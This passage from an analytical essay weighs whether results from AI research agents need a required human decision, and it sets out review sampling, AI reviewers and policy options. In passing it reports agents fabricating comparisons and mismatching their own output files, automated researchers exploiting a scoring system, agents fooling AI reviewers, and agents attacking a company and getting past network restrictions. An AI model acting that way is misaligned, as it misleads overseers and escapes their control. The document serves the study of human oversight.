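so the reviewers would find nothing about half the time. With a detection rate of 30%, roughly what reviewers managed in the trials with planted errors, the chance falls to 26%.

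| Error rate | Detection rate | Checks | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 20 | 51% |
| 5% | 30% | 20 | 26% |
| 5% | 70% | 85 | 95% |
| 20% | 70% | 20 | 95% |

A sample of 20 is therefore likely to expose a process that goes wrong a fifth of the time, but it can't establish that errors are rare. If the error rate were 5%, the five reviewers would need 85 checks to be 95% sure of finding an error, or nearly seven weeks of their time.

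Sampling also leaves most errors in place. In 12 weeks the agents produce 360 results, of which 18 would be flawed at a 5% error rate. Twenty checks would catch 0.7 of these on average and miss the other 17 or so. The sample is useful mainly for revealing problems in the process. Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so a reviewer who finds an error should look for the same fault in other results from the same model, script or dataset, which could lead to several more corrections.

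The reviewers have to choose the sample at random, after the agents have finished. If an agent can predict which results people will check, the sample no longer represents the rest. A company would still need to check every result that could do serious or irreversible harm.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read every result within minutes, so they seem to be the best way to clear a queue. How much they catch depends heavily on whether they see the files behind a paper.

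#### ResearchArena

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers under a system called ResearchArena. They scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the text. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Finally, two members of the team inspected every paper and its files.

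| Agent | Score from the text alone (out of 10) | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When judged on their text alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, at 5.42. After inspecting the files, the team judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Some agents had reported comparisons they had never run, or results that differed from their own output files.

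Different AI systems gave the scores in the third column, so the code and logs don't fully explain why those scores are lower. The last column shows that Claude Code's papers failed to match their records six times as often as Codex's. They still scored slightly higher when the reviewers could see the files. A company that uses AI reviewers should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to stop the paper, rather than let good writing or an original idea offset it in an average score.

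The text-only reviewer was also poor at separating good human-written papers from weak ones. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, while the human reviewers' averages were 6.54 and 5.02. The comparison favours the human reviewers, since their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Even so, a gap of 0.25 points is little help in choosing between two papers.

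All three agents ran on models that their developers have since replaced, so the rates of invented results may have changed. A reviewer who sees only the text would have the same difficulty with a newer model.

#### The study of 936 agents

A larger experiment on the research platform alphaXiv ran from August to November 2026. People at 35 laboratories chose broad themes and set budgets, and 936 agents produced 936 studies and commented on one another's work. One laboratory's agents started a journal in which AI reviewers read the papers and ran the code. Times Higher Education reports that running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

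Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that when important criticisms were tested by rerunning code and checking data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the figure does not imply that half of all the studies are wrong. The report has not been peer reviewed.

The same experiment produced the headline claim that agents do more rigorous research than people. The Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges scored agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and comparable human papers 7.00. These scores are weak evidence that the experiments were sound, because the project also found that AI reviewers overlook errors in experimental code when they read only the text.

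#### Getting AI reviewers to run the code

AI reviewers often don't run code even when they can. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI systems that look for bugs, and running code made up 8% of their activity. Most of the rest was reading and searching. The reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported a problem in it in 80.2%, but found the actual bug in only 56.2%.

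When AI reviewers do examine the code, they can find faults that people would miss. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist described a fault that could make a paper's core data wrong, and wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". Some of the scientists used Claude Code to check whether the criticisms were valid, so part of this evidence rests on one AI system's assessment of another.

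*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) requires a reviewer from a different model family to repeat the study from its records before the agent may revise the paper. All five test runs ended with a paper whose results others can recompute, and the studies needed only a laptop. Repeating a study that took six days on expensive hardware would cost far more, so the reviewer might have to settle for repeating the decisive run.

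Agents also found errors in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project before any person had looked. One group of agents claimed verified bounds for 269 of 289 optimization problems. Other agents later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, the number fell to 203. The researchers did not review the same work independently, so they can't tell how many errors went undetected.

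#### Whether AI review saves human time

An AI reviewer can add to people's work, because someone has to read its comments and decide which are right. After software projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Contributors initially responded to the tool by submitting more pull requests. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up.

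The saving is clearer when AI reviewers decide what people read. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* reports that AI reviewers cut the 315 submissions to Agents4Science to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48. This spared people about three quarters of the reading, at the risk of losing good papers that the AI reviewers rejected. The organisers could estimate that loss by having people read a random sample of the rejected papers. Agents might also learn to write for the AI reviewers. One of the conference's three prize-winning papers investigated whether an agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

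*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar order for ordinary research. Software would check the structure of a submission within minutes, and AI reviewers would test its claims. People would then judge whether the work matters, which would still take days or weeks.

In the earlier example, suppose AI reviewers did enough of the checking to cut the human time per result from two days to one. The five human reviewers could then handle 25 results a week instead of 12.5. With 30 arriving, the queue would still grow by five a week and reach 60 after 12 weeks. The company could stop this growth by adding one more reviewer or by having its agents submit five fewer results a week.

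## The case for and against a required human decision at the end

One objection to requiring a human decision at the end is that the rule defeats its own purpose, because the delay gives developers a reason to remove people from research altogether. A company with a growing review queue can hire another reviewer or run fewer agents, but it can also stop requiring the review.

### From delay to full autonomy

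The objection is a chain of four claims:

1. As agents get faster, review takes up a growing share of the time each study needs.
2. A company that drops the review gets its results sooner.
3. Its competitors notice and feel pressure to do the same.
4. Companies weaken the review or remove it, until results go into use without anyone's approval.

The chain is a reconstruction from points that several writers make separately.

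Faster agents make review a larger share of the work, as they did in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project and in the earlier delay calculation. But this is as much a reason to speed up review as to drop it.

Dropping the final review saves time immediately, but the errors it would have caught may take months to appear. Fixing them can take as much time as dropping the review saved. A manager who compared two teams after a month would still find the team without review ahead, and might drop the review elsewhere too.

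The evidence of pressure from competitors is thinner. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that researchers who decline AI tools lose out to those who use them, and that a developer who holds back leaves the work to others. They also expect competition to push against rules that restrict using results nobody understands. These are forecasts, and they don't single out final review. Competitors can't see much of a company's internal review. They would notice if it released a better model early, but the cause might be more computing power or better ideas rather than less review.

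OpenAI's researchers value agents enough to make some pressure on human review plausible. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The question was hypothetical, but a team that made this trade would have fewer people to check the agents' work.

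There is better evidence that review weakens when reviewers are overloaded. Naito argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently receive more than they can handle, and cites research on patent examiners. When a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Similarly, reviewers at the software company that doubled its output commented on a smaller share of the changes.

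Companies have a reason to keep review, since a signature gives them somebody to hold responsible, and none of this shows that they would abolish it. It seems more likely that review would become a formality. A person who approves thirty results in an afternoon still makes a required decision each time, so by definition the process isn't fully autonomous, but she will stop very few errors.

### Automating everything before the last decision

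A required final decision could also lead to full autonomy even if it causes no delay. If the rule covers only the finished result, a company can comply while agents choose the question, write the plan, run the experiments and draft the paper. The person making the final decision has seen none of this work and may have little to add. The company may eventually conclude that her approval isn't worth having. This argument is also a reconstruction.

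One reply is to require human decisions earlier as well. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems across the whole research process, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend human checkpoints between phases of the work, where they think errors are most likely to spread. An idea may look new but fail when implemented, or an agent may turn experimental logs into claims that the data do not support.

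Some evidence for early checks comes from developers who are otherwise optimistic about autonomy. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designed psychology studies, analysed data from human participants and wrote three manuscripts. Mistakes in the hypothesis or design tended to persist through several rounds of automated checking because later stages built on them. Explicit error checks seldom corrected a false premise once the system had adopted it. Wehr and colleagues see this as a reason for human experts to step in early.

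Companies may want early checks even without a rule. Suppose a study costs $20,000 in computing and one plan in five has a fatal flaw that the final reviewer would catch. The company then wastes an average of $4,000 per study. An early check that catches half of the flawed plans would save an average of $2,000 per study and probably take less than a day of someone's time.

This incentive disappears when studies are cheap. The psychology system cost about $114 per study, excluding payments to participants, so the same check would save about $11. Companies are therefore most likely to let agents do everything before the final decision in cheap computational work, where agents can also produce the most results for the one person making that decision to review.

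### When safety research is urgent

Waiting for people could be dangerous if the research is about preventing harm from AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI systems help developers build more capable AI systems, and another in which they help people make such systems safe. If the first loop runs on fast AI labour while the second depends on slow and scarce human labour, the people working on safety probably won't have enough time unless developers hold back.

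Requiring a human to review every safety finding could delay fixes. If agents find a flaw in a company's monitoring system on Monday and the reviewer isn't free until Friday, the company may train its next model with the flawed system in the meantime.

Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research, but he does not conclude that people should stop evaluating it. He distinguishes between AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts and a "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Developers could build such systems without a hand-off. People might evaluate the work as agents produce it, and intervene only when they find a problem.

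The urgency also depends on whether the company reviews capability research. A required decision puts safety research further behind if it delays only that research, but not if it delays capability research equally. A company could therefore move safety findings to the front of the queue before considering whether to drop the review. Carlsmith still regards restraint in building more capable systems as extremely important.

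#### Why tests do not replace the human argument

Somebody also has to decide what would count as evidence of safety. Suppose agents invent a training method meant to make models honest, and a company accepts it because the resulting models pass a set of honesty tests. The results only show how the models behaved in those tests. To conclude that the models will be honest elsewhere, people need an argument that the tests resemble real use closely enough, and that the agents could not have found a method that gets models to pass without making them honest.

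People would need much the same safety argument for a method invented by a human researcher, so testing doesn't spare them the work of safety assurance. Agents could write the argument, but people would then have to check it, and the researchers at the UK AI Security Institute expect agents to make convincing mistakes in this kind of work. The remaining option is a hand-off, in which people trust the agents to know when they are right.

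This answers the claim that urgent safety research doesn't need human judgment, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every result. People could examine a test carefully once, then let agents run thousands of experiments with it. They would have to examine it again if the agents started to exploit it, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with their scoring system.

People can also make the argument easier by giving agents less freedom. They could specify a fixed procedure in which one model rewrites conversations to provoke misbehaviour in another, instead of letting an agent design its own search for bad behaviour. The search might find less, but people would know much better what a negative result meant.

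How much urgency should count also depends on the type of research. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal methods can check. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking about whether an argument is right. A long wait for a human decision is hard to justify when anyone can repeat the experiment within an hour. But human review may be the only check on a conceptual argument that a new model is safe, even though human judgment of such arguments is unreliable.

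### Are built-in checks better than people?

Wehr and colleagues raise a more direct objection to human review. They write that the quality of human oversight varies between research groups and career stages, and that in some circumstances it "may be poorer" than the checks built into an autonomous system. They are discussing whether publishers should treat AI-written papers differently because human authors supposedly check their work more thoroughly. They present no measurements of human oversight, and several of them work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system.

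The team tested some of the system's built-in checks by rerunning one study three times with the review agents removed from one stage, then doing the same for three other stages. Without review of the methods, the analysis or the write-up, one run in three failed completely. In a separate test, the team removed the component that retrieves published papers, and the system invented an average of six references per output instead of none. These results suggest that the system works better with its checks, although three runs per stage is a small number and the tests did not compare the checks with human reviewers.

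The closest evidence on that comparison favours keeping a human reader. When human scientists evaluated the three finished manuscripts, they found faults that every automated check had missed. One manuscript gave different numbers of participants in different sections and treated two perfectly correlated measures as independent. Another made confusing statements about a threshold that was 70% in the plan and 65% in the analysis. The scientists also praised much of the work, including its data screening and statistical methods.

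Software could probably catch a mismatch in participant numbers. Misrepresented theories and overconfident interpretations, which the scientists complained about, would be harder to check for automatically.

The system's developers also left the decision to launch the experiment to a person, although the system could have launched it itself. That person verified the settings and started recruitment manually, and two experimenters monitored communication with participants. The system was about to contact 288 people, and a mistake at that point would have been harder to undo than an error in a draft.

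Their objection therefore applies most strongly to poor human review. A reviewer who has one hour and only the paper may well do worse than software that reruns the analysis. The company could give the reviewer more time and access to the records, or use both human review and software. Wehr and colleagues themselves want future publishing policies to distinguish real human accountability from a superficial signature.

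#### The evidence for keeping people in charge

Kong and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a much larger body of research. They consider human-governed collaboration more reliable than full autonomy. In this arrangement, AI systems do much of the work and people remain responsible for judgment and interpretation.

Some of the evidence from Kong and colleagues concerns failures of autonomous work. AI-generated research ideas lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do when carried out. The best reported scores on specialised tests of novel research code were around 37% to 39%. Kong and colleagues also describe rebuttals (authors' replies to reviewers) containing promises of changes that never appeared in the revised paper.

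Their best evidence for collaboration comes from a randomised study at the ICLR 2025 conference, in which an AI system gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews. The feedback improved the reviews in 89% of cases and did not affect acceptance rates. This is good evidence for giving human reviewers AI help, but it doesn't show what happens when a human decision is added to research that agents have already done and checked.

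The failure rates are a reason to check agents' work, but they don't settle that question either, because the checker might be another program. The scores may also be out of date, since the survey covers developments only up to June 2026. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on short research tasks doubled between March and October.

A fair test would compare how many errors are found by the built-in checks alone, by human reviewers with the full run records, and by both together, using the same set of results, some with planted errors. It would also have to record the hours spent, since human review that finds a few more errors but takes ten times as long might be worthwhile only for some decisions.

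### Control without keeping up

Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that people will not keep up with research agents, first in volume and later in ability. One response would be to let agents produce and check the results, and for people to use whatever came out. The two researchers call this coherent and see no need for people to review results for correctness once agents do it at least as well.

Supporters of a required human decision would keep it even when people cannot follow the research, because people can still control how the research is used. No chess player can follow the best chess programs, but people decide what to use them for. Giving up that control has costs that an error rate does not include.

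One argument for requiring a human decision at the end is that a correct result can be dangerous. When researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known nerve agents. A reviewer who checked only whether the predictions were accurate might approve them all. Someone also has to decide whether to release them, and a person can do that without understanding every step of the calculation.

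The example also shows a weakness of deciding only at the end. By then the list of molecules exists, and an agent or an intruder could copy it. Refusing the study at the start would be safer.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also worry that nobody would notice when a whole field had gone wrong, because agents share blind spots. People would hand the choice of research topics to the agents and the few organisations that run them. If a field stopped training human experts, it could not quickly replace them if it later needed them.

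These are good reasons to keep people who understand the field and have time to study samples of the work, but weaker reasons to make those people sign every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that keeping a person on every result is no longer possible, though they admit that they cannot say exactly what human experts will do as agents improve. In OpenAI's November survey, one of the company's researchers thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but did not know how long that would last.

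A required human decision at the end also partly answers the argument from competition. Even if nobody can slow the production of results, a journal, a regulator or an engineer can refuse to rely on a result until a person has accepted it. A company that got its results sooner by skipping review would then be unable to publish or sell them any sooner.

This works only when someone outside the company wants to use the finding. If the company wants to use the finding about duplicate pages in its own next model, it doesn't need an outsider to accept it. Outsiders therefore have the hardest time stopping the developers with the strongest reason to skip review.

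### What developers did in 2026

The argument that delay leads step by step to full autonomy implies that developers will loosen human control as their agents get faster, partly because of competition. Their conduct in 2026 was mixed. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents did three days of work for every day a human researcher worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was at the same time warning of the risks and hoping for a slowdown.

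#### Evidence for the chain

*OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This shows that the company wants agents to do much more of the research, but not that it wants to use their results without approval. A system could do everything from the question to the paper and still wait for a person's decision. In November, OpenAI wrote that its reports on AI-driven research should not be read to mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI systems.

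Anthropic is a better example of a company weakening a costly safety commitment because of competition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. But the pledge concerned the development of AI models, so the change is weak evidence of how Anthropic approves individual research results.

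#### Evidence against it

OpenAI accepted several delays later in the year. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got past network restrictions during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

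These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept delays despite competition. However, each followed a security failure that was obvious once discovered. A wrong research finding may show no obvious sign of error, so the same company could pause work after an agent escapes and still rush its reviews.

The documented working time of OpenAI's safety and alignment researchers also rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. This is evidence against a general retreat from human involvement, but the figure doesn't show how much of the time went into reviewing agents' results.

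Commitments to outside evaluators are the most recent test. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

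The agreements let some outsiders closely examine evidence that the company could have kept private. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

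Even with full access, the evaluators would not be doing a final review of research, because they are assessing models, tests and monitoring systems, and most individual findings will never reach them. OpenAI says their work will complement its safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. If a company required an accepted safety case before further training, someone would have to decide whether to accept it, but that person might rely on hundreds of research results that nobody had reviewed.

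None of these events isolates the effect of final review, because developers were responding to security failures, competitors, public criticism and better models all at once. Better evidence would be a dated record of a company's rules for approving research, with the time each review took and the reason for each rule change. If the company relaxed its rules mainly where review queues were longest, the proposed causal chain would look much more convincing.

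### Policies between full review and full autonomy

A company has options between requiring a human decision on every result and requiring none. It could require a decision only for some uses, let people object to results, or stop requiring approval once agents have a good record.

| Policy | If nobody responds | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A human decision on every result | The result stays unused | Speed, and possibly careful reading |
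| A human decision only for high-stakes or irreversible uses | Other results go into use | A check on results that seem harmless |
| Review by exception | The result goes into use | Any guarantee that somebody has looked at it |
| Autonomy earned through a measured error record | Results of the approved kind go into use | Protection from rare errors and from changes since the measurement |

#### High-stakes and irreversible uses

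Gusev and Bernal Neira want the need for a human decision to depend on how much harm a result could do and whether anyone could undo it, as well as on measured error rates. Sorting results by risk saves reviewers' time.

The trouble is that important decisions may rest on many unimportant results. Suppose the decision to train a large model relies on ten small findings that no person has checked, and each has an independent 5% chance of being seriously wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

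1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A reviewer who examines only the final recommendation may miss problems in the findings behind it. She needs a list of those findings and time to check the ones that could change the decision. If she has both, the company can wait to check findings until something important depends on them.

#### Review by exception

The arrangement that Carlsmith describes, in which people intervene only when they find a problem, removes the queue. It also means that an overworked reviewer lets results through instead of delaying them, as she would if her decision were required.

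By the definition used so far, this is full autonomy. Carlsmith would not call it a hand-off, because people can still make a real difference. The size of that difference depends on how often they look. If they examine 40% of results in time and find 70% of the errors in those results, they stop 28% of all errors. If every result required a human decision, equally careful reviewers would stop 70%.

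A required decision loses its advantage over review by exception when reviewers are overloaded. If they hurry through every result and find only 28% of the errors, about the same share that peer reviewers found in the trials with planted errors, they stop no more errors than they would under review by exception, and everything takes longer. A company should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch before assuming that a required decision is safer.

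A fixed waiting period would help. The company could hold each result for three days and let anyone with access to the records object. This slows the work somewhat but gives people a realistic chance to intervene. It is still a poor policy for an irreversible action, because an objection on the fourth day comes too late.

#### Autonomy earned through an error record

Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that a field could accept a given kind of result without a human reading each one, once audits show that agents review that kind as reliably as experts do. The field would set the standard in advance and repeat the audits for every new model. A system might qualify to review statistical calculations but not to judge whether a safety test is adequate.

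How long this takes depends on the standard. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of results contain a serious error, and its reviewers find 70% of the errors in the results they check. If they check *n* random results and find nothing wrong, *n* must satisfy

(1 − 0.01 × 0.7)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires 427 checks. At two days each, this would take five full-time reviewers about 34 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so the company might have to start again several times before it finished. By the earlier calculation, a 5% standard would need only 85 checks. Automatic grading would make the stricter standard much easier to meet.

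The number of errors can also grow even when the error rate is low. Naito makes this point in response to the claim that weak oversight is acceptable if AI errs less often than people. If people produce 1,000 results and 5% are seriously wrong, they make 50 serious errors, while agents that produce 10,000 results with 1% seriously wrong make 100. The company should therefore set a limit on the expected number of serious errors as well as on the rate.

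An error record is also least informative about the rarest and worst outcomes. A model might make no serious mistake in 427 ordinary studies and then make one in the study that decides whether to release its successor. So even a company with an excellent record has reason to require a human decision before it uses a finding in a way it cannot reverse. For low-stakes findings that somebody will test again, relying on a measured record or a waiting period seems to use reviewers' time better than requiring them to sign off on each one.

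#### What the law requires

The EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each research result. Naito explains that Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address problems. That duty applies to certain AI systems because of how people use them, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 14 would not require a human signature on an internal study of duplicate web pages, although a product based on the study might need human oversight.

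Other institutions require human decisions at particular points. Wehr and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics committee before their system's experiment began, but such a committee approves only the plan for a study. They also report that all major scientific publishers require human authors or a substantial human contribution. A company that never publishes a result does not have to meet this requirement.
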